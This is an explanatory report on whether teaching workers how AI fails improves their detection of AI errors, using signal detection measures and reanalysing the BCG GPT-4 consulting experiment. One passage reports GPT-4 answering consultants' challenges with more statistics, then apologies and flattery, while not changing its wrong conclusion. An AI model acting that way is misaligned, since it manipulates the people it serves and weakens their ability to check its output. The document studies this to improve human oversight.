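# Does teaching people how AI fails help them catch its errors?

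## What counts as catching an AI error, and how studies measure it

People who use AI at work often get some teaching about its mistakes, such as a half-day course on how chatbots work, a handout on writing prompts, or a line on the screen saying that answers can be wrong. The hope is that someone who knows that AI fails, or knows where it fails, will notice a wrong answer and decline to use it. To find out whether this works, studies need to measure separately whether taught users reject more wrong answers and whether they have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because a user who rejects more answers of every kind will also reject more wrong ones.

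Employers who give staff an AI tool commonly rely on them to check its output, and lawmakers rely on much the same thing. Since July 2026, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply AI systems, or use them professionally, to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the people who operate those systems for them. This text, adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament, replaced a duty to ensure that literacy, and it expressly does not require organisations to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

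The Act also calls for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, starting in December 2027. But current legislation does not define the competencies overseers will need, as Vicente and Matute point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists training among the proposed remedies for weak oversight, but notes that its benefits look inconsistent.

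### Kinds of teaching

"Training" covers at least five rather different things, and a result for one of them need not carry over to the rest.

A general lesson, also known as AI literacy training, explains how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to use them sensibly. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, suggests that organisations start with the basics of data and AI, an overview of the technologies (including large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots), and general opportunities and risks. Prompt training is narrower and teaches people to word a request well, supply context or break a job into steps. It mainly aims to get better answers from the system, and any gain in catching bad ones is a by-product.

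A warning can be a single sentence telling users that the AI makes mistakes, and sometimes how often ("this system is wrong in 20% of cases"). A warning read once before starting work is a very brief lesson. A disclaimer under every answer is closer to part of the interface, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) accordingly puts disclaimers and prompt training in different categories in its table of earlier experiments.

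The remaining two kinds concern a particular system. A briefing on one model's failures gives the user one or more failure patterns, which are descriptions of a kind of input that the model often gets wrong. An invented example is "this model misreads totals when a table runs over two pages". Practice with feedback has the user judge a series of the AI's answers and learn after each one whether it was right. It need not include any descriptions of failures, so the user works out any pattern alone.

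Real courses mix these. A morning workshop might include a lecture, some prompting tips and a few examples of famous AI blunders, and researchers can't tell which part caused any improvement unless they test each one separately.

### Accepting and rejecting

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Some researchers define over-reliance more broadly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also includes letting the AI make a decision it should not have been given. But like most of the field, it treats over-reliance as a behavior, not a feeling. A questionnaire may therefore show that people trust AI less after a course even if they still accept exactly the same answers as before.

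The hit rate is the share of wrong AI answers that a user rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right AI answers that the user rejects. A user with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 accepts three in ten wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejects one in ten right answers (under-reliance).

Counting is harder with long texts, because a report or summary can be mostly right. One solution is to count individual statements. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe checking tasks in which a draft contains some unsupported statements among true ones. Correcting an unsupported statement counts as a hit, and changing a true one counts as a false alarm. They also observe that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, since a candidate who strikes out every line of the draft would get full marks. They work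 for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind of checking.

### Discrimination and criterion

The hit rate depends both on how well a person can tell bad answers from good ones and on how ready that person is to reject any answer. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists developed it for judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether there was a faint tone or whether a scan shows disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

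Suppose that each AI answer strikes the user as more or less suspicious. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but there is overlap, since some errors look perfectly fine and some correct answers look odd. The user needs a cut-off, a level of suspicion above which an answer gets rejected. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that right answers arouse. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

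d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

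A user who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. Rejecting 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones gives a d′ of about 2, which is good. The value of c is zero when the user's cut-off is midway between the two averages, positive when it is higher, and negative when it is lower. A fall in c means that the user now needs less suspicion to reject an answer.

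If a test contains four errors and a user catches all four, the hit rate is 1 and its z-score is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones, which may not be true. Labels also differ between papers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls following correct advice a "hit" and following incorrect advice a "false alarm". Swapping the labels this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing criteria across studies have to check which convention each study uses.

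### An invented example

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. One user has just finished a course on how AI fails, and another has had no such teaching.

| | Untaught user | Taught user |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Errors caught (of 10) | 5 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected (of 90) | 18 | 27 |
| Right decisions to accept or reject (of 100) | 77 | 69 |
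| d′ | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For the untaught user, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.84 and c is 0.42. For the taught user, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 0.78 and c is about 0.14.

Discrimination is no better after the course, even though the firm that ran it could truthfully report that it raised error detection by a fifth, from five errors to six. The criterion shifted, so the taught user rejects more of everything, whether correct or not. The untaught user could have matched the result without the course by becoming more suspicious. With d′ still at 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, the formula predicts a hit rate of about 0.62, slightly above the taught user's.

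The drop from 0.84 to 0.78 could easily be due to chance, so it shouldn't be read as harm. When one person judges only 10 wrong answers, their hit rate has a standard error of about 0.16. A study needs many users, many wrong answers, or both to estimate d′ with useful precision.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) plots how often people follow correct advice on the horizontal axis and how often they override incorrect advice on the vertical axis. Better discrimination would move a group towards the upper right. In the invented example, the user moves up and to the left, because they override incorrect advice more often (60%, up from 50%) but follow correct advice less often (70%, down from 80%).

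A shift in criterion can still be worthwhile. The taught user catches one more error but rejects nine more right answers, so on these numbers the change helps only when one missed error does more harm than nine needless rejections. That is clearly so if the error is a tenfold overdose and a needless rejection takes a minute with a reference book, but not if each rejection means an afternoon of rework on a document where mistakes hardly matter. Peh and colleagues say users should set a higher bar for rejecting answers the more the right answers outnumber the wrong ones, and the more harm a false alarm does relative to a miss. Still, an employer who wants only a lower bar could try asking staff to check more, so a course on how AI fails ought to offer something beyond that.

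### Why the final answer can mislead

Many studies report team accuracy instead of either rate. Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are right when a person works with an AI. Employers often care about it most, but it also depends on how good the person is at the task without help and how good the AI is.

Berger and colleagues give a formula that makes the dependence plain. It applies to questions with two possible answers, where the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, and sticks with the original whenever the two agree. Let p be the share of questions that the person gets right alone and q the share that the AI gets right, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. With the labels used above, and with the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F taken only over cases where the two disagree,

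team accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)H + (1 − p)q(1 − F)

The terms cover three cases: the person and the AI are both right, the person is right and rejects a wrong AI answer, or the person is wrong and accepts a right AI answer. If both are wrong, they agree, so the final answer is wrong.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and the other rates are those from the example, team accuracy is 88.1% for the untaught user and 86.1% for the taught one. Both would have scored 90% by accepting every AI answer. With these rates, the taught user does better than the untaught one only if the person is right more than 90% of the time, and so is better at the task than the AI. A course that changes how people treat AI answers in the same way for everyone could therefore raise accuracy among experts and lower it among novices.

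A wrong final answer need not mean that someone missed an AI error. An analyst may rightly distrust a chatbot's sales forecast, redo the calculation and get a different wrong number. In that case, the analyst caught the error but could not correct it. Or the forecast may have been correct and the analyst replaced it with a wrong one, so there was no AI error to catch. A right final answer is also ambiguous, because someone who never changes their initial answer in response to advice will reject plenty of wrong advice without detecting any errors.

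To separate these cases, a study has to record the decision itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) have people answer each question alone, show them the AI's advice, and then ask again. In their multiple-choice task, someone who switches from one wrong option to another on the AI's advice counts as over-relying, even though their score has not changed. They also calculate the best accuracy a person could have reached by always siding with whichever was right, themselves or the AI. This is below 100% if both were wrong on any question. The method cannot show a decision when the person's first answer already matches the AI's, and Bo and colleagues leave those cases out of the reliance figures. That is reasonable, but it excludes the errors that people may be least likely to notice, the ones they would have made themselves.

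### Which comparisons can show an effect of teaching

The most dependable way for a firm to find out whether its course works is to randomly assign half the staff to take it, then have everyone judge a mixture of right and wrong AI answers without knowing which is which. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If their hit rates, false-alarm rates or d′ differ by more than chance would produce, the course is the likely cause. The test needs right answers as well as wrong ones because a test made up entirely of wrong answers yields a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether people got better at spotting errors or just rejected more answers.

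The experiment by Bo and colleagues follows this design, although it compares ways of presenting advice rather than lessons. It randomly assigns each participant to a version, shows right and wrong advice equally often, and pays a small bonus for correct answers. Showing so much wrong advice is efficient because the hit rate is calculated only from those cases. It is also unrealistic, and Bo and colleagues caution that the resulting team accuracy does not estimate how well people would do with the actual model. Asking people to answer first is unrealistic too, because it makes them think about the question, while many everyday users turn to the AI before they have thought about it at all. The procedure may therefore overstate how well those users catch errors.

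Other designs are cheaper and much more common, but they cannot show whether the course helped. If everyone takes the course and is tested only afterwards, there is nothing to compare their hit rate with. A hit rate of 0.70 might be a large improvement, or it might be what the same people would have managed the week before. Testing staff before and after the course is not enough, because people improve at a test by taking it, the second set of questions may be easier, and the supplier may have updated the model in between. Adding a control group that takes both tests without the course addresses all three problems. Comparing volunteers with people who did not sign up is still unreliable, because the volunteers were probably warier, or keener, to begin with.

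On feedback forms, participants report that they learned a lot and now feel able to spot mistakes. Peh and colleagues note that such reports measure people's beliefs about their skill rather than the skill itself. An exam on AI also would not show whether people can catch errors, because someone can know that language models hallucinate, meaning that they state invented things as fact, and still miss a hallucination in a memo when they are short of time.

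Even with random assignment, people who have just spent an hour learning about AI errors can guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and may reject more answers to oblige. That would mainly affect the criterion, which is another reason to measure both rates. Giving the control group an equally long lesson on something else equalizes time and attention, but does little to prevent the guessing. Most experiments also test people within minutes of the lesson, so they don't measure whether people still check the AI's work three months later.

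## Why teaching might help and why it might backfire

To catch an error after the lesson, a user has to suspect the answer, decide to check it, be able to check it, and act on what the check finds. The chance of catching the error is the product of the chances of each step, so a lesson can improve one step a lot and still barely raise the share of errors caught if another step is unlikely.

In an invented example, a user suspects half of all wrong answers, checks 60% of the ones they suspect, finds the error in 60% of those checks, and acts on 90% of the errors they find. Their hit rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16%. A lesson that gets them to suspect 80% of wrong answers raises it to about 26%. If the user knows so little about the subject that their checks find only 10% of the errors, the same lesson raises the hit rate from 2.7% to 4.3%.

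Users can also reject an answer on suspicion alone, without checking it. This is quicker, but they then lose correct answers that a check would have confirmed.

### What each kind of teaching can reach

People tend to accept what others tell them, which psychologists call truth bias. One proposed reason is that most of what people hear from each other is true, according to *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*. People might accept answers from an AI that is right nine times out of ten for the same reason. The bias may not extend to news, which many people already distrust, so a lesson that changes how people see a source could make them more suspicious of it.

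A warning affects how suspicious users are and little else. A general lesson does the same, perhaps with some advice on how to check answers. A briefing on one model's failures can direct users' suspicion at particular answers, and so can practice with feedback. Prompt training addresses none of the four steps directly. A course that teaches people to ask for sources may make checking easier, but it may also leave them less suspicious than before. None of these teaches the subject knowledge that checking can require, such as accounting for someone who has to check accounts.

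Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. According to the Center for Engaged Learning's *Unlocking the Link Between Generative AI Confidence and Critical Thinking Skills*, they suggest that AI tools should help users overcome barriers of awareness, motivation and ability. These roughly match suspecting an error, deciding to check and being able to check. A lesson on how AI fails mainly addresses awareness. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers in food science, notes that AI tools in general need to do more than put evidence within reach, since users may not look at it.

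Acting on a check is hard because someone whose own answer differs from the AI's has to decide which of the two is wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of only about 0.43, which means people were not much good at telling when to keep their own answer.

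### When a check is worth making

A simple rule can illustrate the decision to check. Nobody has measured people following it exactly. Check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of error that the user believes in, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of the check. Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and expects a check to find 60% of errors. An error that slips through costs 200 minutes of rework, and a check takes 10 minutes. Then 0.10 × 0.6 × 200 is 12, which exceeds 10, so the analyst checks.

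Suppose the analyst then takes a lesson in prompting and comes to believe that well-prompted answers are wrong only 5% of the time. The left-hand side drops to 6, which is below 10, so the analyst stops checking, although nobody in the lesson advised it. With these numbers, the analyst stops checking once the believed error rate falls below about 8.3%.

Whether the analyst is wrong to stop checking depends on whether better prompts really have halved the errors. If 10 answers in 100 are still wrong, stopping saves 1,000 minutes of checks but lets through six errors that the analyst would have caught, which lose 1,200 minutes. If only five are wrong, stopping lets through three such errors, which lose 600 minutes, so the analyst is right to stop. The hit rate falls to zero in both cases, so a lower hit rate after a prompting course doesn't prove harm unless the study also reports how many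 errors remained and how much time they lost.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a similar comparison in a simulation where agents solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it. Leaving partly right answers aside, verifying is better than accepting when the effort of verifying is less than the product of three probabilities: the believed chance of an error, the chance of detecting it, and the agent's chance of solving the task unaided. The simpler rule omits the third probability, on the assumption that a user who finds an error can fix it. If the analyst can fix only 70% of the errors found, the original 12 becomes 8.4, and checking is no longer worthwhile even before the prompting lesson.

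Biswas also assumes that agents learn the truth about an answer only by verifying it, and that using answers unverified gives them a noisier and overly favorable impression. If real users are like that, an analyst who wrongly stops checking also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. When agents in the simulation could see others accepting answers unchecked, and found this reassuring, the model's measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 in a setting with hard tasks and a poor AI. These agents were simulated, but the result suggests that the effect of a good lesson could wear off in an office where nobody else checks.

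Experiments support the idea that people weigh effort against benefit here. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow and larger rewards for correct answers reduced it further. These studies changed c and L, though, while most teaching about AI failure tries to change p.

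The best evidence on p among these sources comes from a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, one of 35 studies reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). People told about possible AI errors checked more thoroughly. Stressing participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect, which doesn't quite fit the rule, since responsibility should make a missed error feel more serious.

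Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI systems improve, their remaining errors get harder to detect. This means p and d may both fall, so better AI does not necessarily make the value of checking easier to judge.

### Rival accounts of what a lesson does

Researchers have proposed, or their findings suggest, at least five accounts of what happens to users after a lesson. These accounts predict different changes in the two rates.

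| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of where errors lie | Up | Level or down | Up |
| General shift towards rejection | Up | Up | Unchanged |
| Confidence in the AI, or in one's prompts | Down | Level or down | Down, if users check less |
| Too little subject knowledge to check | Little change, or up with suspicion | Little change, or up with suspicion | Unchanged |
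| Fluent answers that persuade during checking | Down | Level or down | Unchanged or down |

A course might teach people a useful failure pattern but also make them overconfident, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the hit rate unchanged.

### Knowing where the errors are, or just being warier

The case for teaching comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which argues that people work well with an AI when they have an accurate picture of its error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. An inaccurate picture can lead them to rely on the AI too much for some inputs and too little for others.

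To test this, the researchers had people run a factory line in a game with an AI called Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and overriding Marvin earned nothing, so players did better on average by overriding whenever the chance of error was above 20%. They scored higher when a single short rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two. The researchers deliberately removed any need for skill at the task itself, which makes the test of this account cleaner but overstates how well it applies to real work.

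The possible gain is large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 84 of those errors are among 200 answers about long tables. A user who knows this and rejects all 200 without checking them would have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%. Checking the 200 answers would lower the false-alarm rate.

People may find it hard to use what they learn about how an AI fails. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. Someone with that expectation who is told that an AI is bad at long tables will either conclude that it is bad in general or treat the problem as a minor flaw in a good system.

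A related task, spotting AI-made images, shows what success would look like. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts learned the visual flaws that give AI-made images away, and their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, rose by 0.36. Their criterion, which measures bias toward one answer, fell by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant, even though the lesson had used 50 AI-made images and only seven real ones. However, this is only a before-and-after comparison, and spotting fake images differs from spotting wrong answers. The account would be weakened if users could correctly describe a model's failure pattern but still rejected answers inside and outside it at about the same rates as before.

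Research on lie detection is less encouraging. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, applied signal detection theory to judgements of truth and deception. They found that neither training nor experience made people better at telling the two apart, but both appeared to make people more inclined to see deception. A lesson about AI errors could similarly make people more inclined to see errors without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, especially if all its examples are errors.

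But that shift doesn't have to happen. Blair (2006), in *From the Field*, found that small changes to a police training curriculum could affect the bias. Misinformation researchers have had a similar argument about "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulation before they meet it. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of eight studies, and quotes the researchers as finding no added response bias.

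Whether teaching gives people knowledge or only makes them warier probably depends on what is taught, and research on lie detection and fake news can't settle the question for AI. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng similarly argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and that remedies should fit the reason. If people catch more AI errors after teaching but don't reject more correct answers, wariness alone can't explain the improvement.

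### Confidence, and confidence in what

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which some observers learned the Reid technique, which police use to judge whether suspects are lying, before watching taped interviews. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones. A lesson that teaches AI users poor cues, for instance that invented facts always sound vague, might well have the same effect.

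With AI, it matters whether people are confident in the tool or in themselves. Lee and colleagues found that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). These are only self-reports, but they suggest that a prompting course is riskier if it raises people's trust in the AI than if it raises their trust in their own judgement, provided that their judgement is sound.

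Boston Consulting Group has suggested that overconfidence may explain why its trained consultants did badly on one task, and Romeo and Conti link overconfidence to moderate knowledge of AI. To test this explanation properly, a study would have to measure how confident users are and how much they check the AI's answers, as well as which answers they reject. If trained users are more confident than untrained users but check just as often and catch just as many errors, their extra confidence is not causing the harm.

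### Checks that fail

The problem may be that AI output is hard to check. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work by Lyell and Coiera, which found that the harder an automated system's output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. The rule suggests one reason. If the analyst knows little about the subject and d is 0.3 instead of 0.6, then at a believed error rate of 10% checking has a value of 6, which doesn't justify the 10 minutes it takes.

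In a mammogram study that Romeo and Conti describe, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80% to 20%, and that of highly experienced ones from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the experts made many more errors. Another study in the review gave students knowledge about lending while they evaluated loans with an AI, and they relied less on its incorrect predictions. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people catch errors, although the students may simply have become more likely to reject any prediction, right or wrong.

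Berger and colleagues found that people who did better without AI also did better with it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people need subject knowledge to catch AI's errors, because by their own formula unaided skill raises team accuracy anyway. A better test would be to give novices and experts the same lesson on AI. If novices' d′ rose as much as experts' on errors that take subject knowledge to recognise, a lack of that knowledge could hardly be what holds novices back.

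A user may also start checking an answer and be talked out of it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people mistake polished style for reliability, and *VArify* cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations. Chatbots can also argue back. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants as they worked on a business case with GPT-4. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically defended it with more statistics. When they challenged it further, it apologized and flattered them, then offered a wider range of arguments, usually without changing its conclusion.

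GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. Walsh describes what the model wrote but doesn't count how often consultants gave in. If they often did, teaching people to "challenge the AI" could lower the share of errors they catch, so the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. An experiment could randomly assign users to check inside the chat or against an independent source, with equal time for each. If both groups caught the same share of errors, persuasion would be a poor explanation for the errors they missed.

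## The consulting-firm experiment: trained staff and a task the AI got wrong

Some of the most direct workplace evidence on training comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in May and June 2023. Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short lesson on using it. One task was a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and the consultants who had taken the lesson did worst on it.

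Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. They call it jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

### Two sets of tasks

The participants were junior consultants who had volunteered, and each did one of two tasks. One group of 385 worked on a product launch. They answered 18 questions that involved work such as thinking up a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could answer these questions well from simple prompts. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers and BCG had designed to be hard for GPT-4.

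Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which measured their unaided skill. To encourage people to try hard, BCG counted an honest effort towards the annual bonus, except for the bottom 5%, and told managers who was in the top 20%. There was no reward for finishing early.

The business case concerns Kleding, an invented clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. Its chief executive wants to invest in one brand to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to study a spreadsheet of financial results by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They then wrote a memo that picked a brand, defended the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

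Details in the interview notes change what the spreadsheet's figures mean, although the figures seem enough to answer the question on their own. GPT-4 tended to miss this even when given the instructions, the figures and the interviews. According to BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the case was complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong. Consultants could still get it right by working through the material themselves or by prompting GPT-4 to think it through better. Someone who only compared GPT-4's argument with the spreadsheet would probably have found nothing wrong.

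### What the lesson contained

Candelon and colleagues describe the training as a crash course of about 30 minutes in three parts, "tell, show, and do". Participants heard about good practice in using GPT-4, saw an example of it on a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished. Those about to do the business case also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems, saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and were warned against relying on it heavily for such work.

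The journal article describes the training differently, as an overview of prompt engineering, with videos and documents showing effective ways to use the tool. The two descriptions are compatible, and together they suggest that the training mainly taught prompting, with a warning and one example of failure added. Neither description suggests that consultants learned a failure pattern that applied to the case, such as "GPT-4 overlooks interview remarks that qualify the figures".

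The practice round may also have raised people's trust in GPT-4 just before it went wrong, if GPT-4 handled the baseline task well or merely wrote about it convincingly. That task closely resembled the later case. It asked which of Kleding's three sales channels deserved most attention, and it also came with a spreadsheet and interviews.

### Fewer right answers, in less time and better prose

| Business case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
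|---|---|---|---|
| People | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of memo (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two GPT-4 groups scored 19 percentage points below the control group, which worked without AI. BCG's figure of 23% is this gap divided by the control group's score.

Because assignment was random, about 84.5% of the people in each GPT-4 group could presumably have found the right brand unaided, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. If the other 15.5% would have chosen wrongly anyway, that accounts for about 18 of the 35 wrong answers in the untrained group and 19 of the 50 in the trained group. The remaining 17 and 31 are the net increases in wrong answers from working with GPT-4, without and with the lesson.

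Skill at the task only partly protected people. Across all three groups, consultants who had answered the baseline question correctly were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, and those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely. But Candelon and colleagues report that even the top performers on the baseline did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

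Other graders, who did not know which brand was right, rated how clear, coherent and persuasive the memos were. Memos written with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they recommended the right brand. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7 after adjustment for the writers' backgrounds and baseline scores, while right memos written without it averaged 6. So a manager reading these memos could not have relied on the quality of the argument to tell whether the answer was right.

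On the shoe questions, where GPT-4 did well, the lesson helped a little. Graders gave the answers an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the lesson, so the lesson raised the score by about 3%. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the lesson had no effect, was between 0.014 and 0.025 for these grades. When design students regraded all the answers, their grades showed a slightly smaller advantage, with p-values of 0.049 to 0.070.

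### Did the lesson make people worse?

Candelon and colleagues write that the trained consultants did "considerably worse on average" than the untrained ones. This describes the averages correctly, but it is much less certain that the lesson caused the difference.

The trained group scored 24.5 points below the group without AI, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But that gap combines the effect of GPT-4 with the effect of the lesson. The lesson's own effect is the 10.6-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups. If the trained group had done as well as the untrained GPT-4 group, 88 of its 125 members would have been right instead of 75.

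Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this difference with and without adjusting for baseline skill and background, and got p-values of 0.082, 0.095 and 0.088. If the lesson had no effect, roughly one experiment in eleven would show a gap at least this large in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the two percentages, runs from 22 percentage points worse with the lesson to 1 point better.

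The groups were too small to settle whether the lesson hurt performance. Even if it truly lowered performance by 10.6 points, an experiment of this size would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about four times in ten. Each group would need roughly 310 people for an 80% chance of reaching it.

To bring trained consultants up to the level of those without AI, the lesson would have had to raise their score 14 points above the untrained group's. The same interval makes even a gain of 2 or 3 points unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this lesson did not help much on this case, but only suggestive evidence that it did harm.

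The experiment used only one case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as an inherent limitation, so it is unknown whether the same would happen on others. All 244 people with GPT-4 faced the same trap, and even thousands more participants would not show how the lesson affects people facing a different one. The consultants also used an old model, the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do tasks that earlier ones could not. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to current systems, even if people still get fluent wrong answers from a tool that is usually good.

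### A wrong brand is not always a missed error

The experiment did not directly measure whether consultants caught GPT-4's errors. Some may have prompted it well enough to get the right brand, and others may have rejected its wrong choice and then picked the other wrong brand.

Candelon and colleagues write that even participants who were warned did not challenge GPT-4's output. That can't be true of all of them, since 60% of the trained group chose the right brand. Many must have challenged the wrong answer, ignored it or never received it.

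The business case also provides no false-alarm rate, because it had only one question and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The shoe questions can't be used to calculate one, since different people answered them and they had no single right answer. Without that rate, it is impossible to calculate d′ for either group or to say whether the lesson changed it.

On the shoe questions, Candelon and colleagues found that the more people's answers departed from GPT-4's draft, the lower the answers tended to rank for quality. Each 10% of divergence went with a drop of about 17 percentile points. This is only a correlation, but it suggests an explanation for both halves of the experiment. If the lesson made people rely on GPT-4 more in general, their scores would rise where GPT-4 was good and fall where it was bad. That would be a shift in criterion towards accepting answers, the opposite of what a warning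 should produce.

### Overconfidence and other explanations

BCG suggests that the lesson made people overconfident in their own ability to use GPT-4. This is a conjecture, which the researchers infer from the lower scores rather than from a measurement of confidence.

The time people spent on the case fits the idea. Trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than untrained ones, or six and a half minutes sooner after adjusting for background and time spent on the baseline task. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 before adjustment and less than 0.001 after it). The lesson didn't make people faster at everything. On the shoe questions, trained consultants took slightly longer to reach the last question, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

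But people can stop early for reasons other than confidence. The lesson may have taught them to get a complete memo from GPT-4 with fewer prompts. They may also have been tired, because the untrained group had no substitute lesson of the same length, and the trained group may have started the case after an extra half-hour of work.

Better prompts might also have drawn more convincing wrong answers out of GPT-4, but the coherence ratings give this little support. Among people who chose the wrong brand, memos scored higher than those written without AI by about 1.4 points in the trained group and 1.8 in the untrained group, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.53). The trained group wrote clearly better memos than the untrained group only among people who chose the right brand. But this is a weak test, because graders saw only the finished memos, not the chats that had persuaded their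 writers.

### Checking AI output in BCG's later studies

BCG's next experiment directly measured overconfidence in the AI, rather than in one's own skill at using it. In March and April 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science tasks outside their usual skills (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it for technical problems. The control group had no ChatGPT but spent the same time learning to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. In all, 487 people completed both of their assigned tasks.

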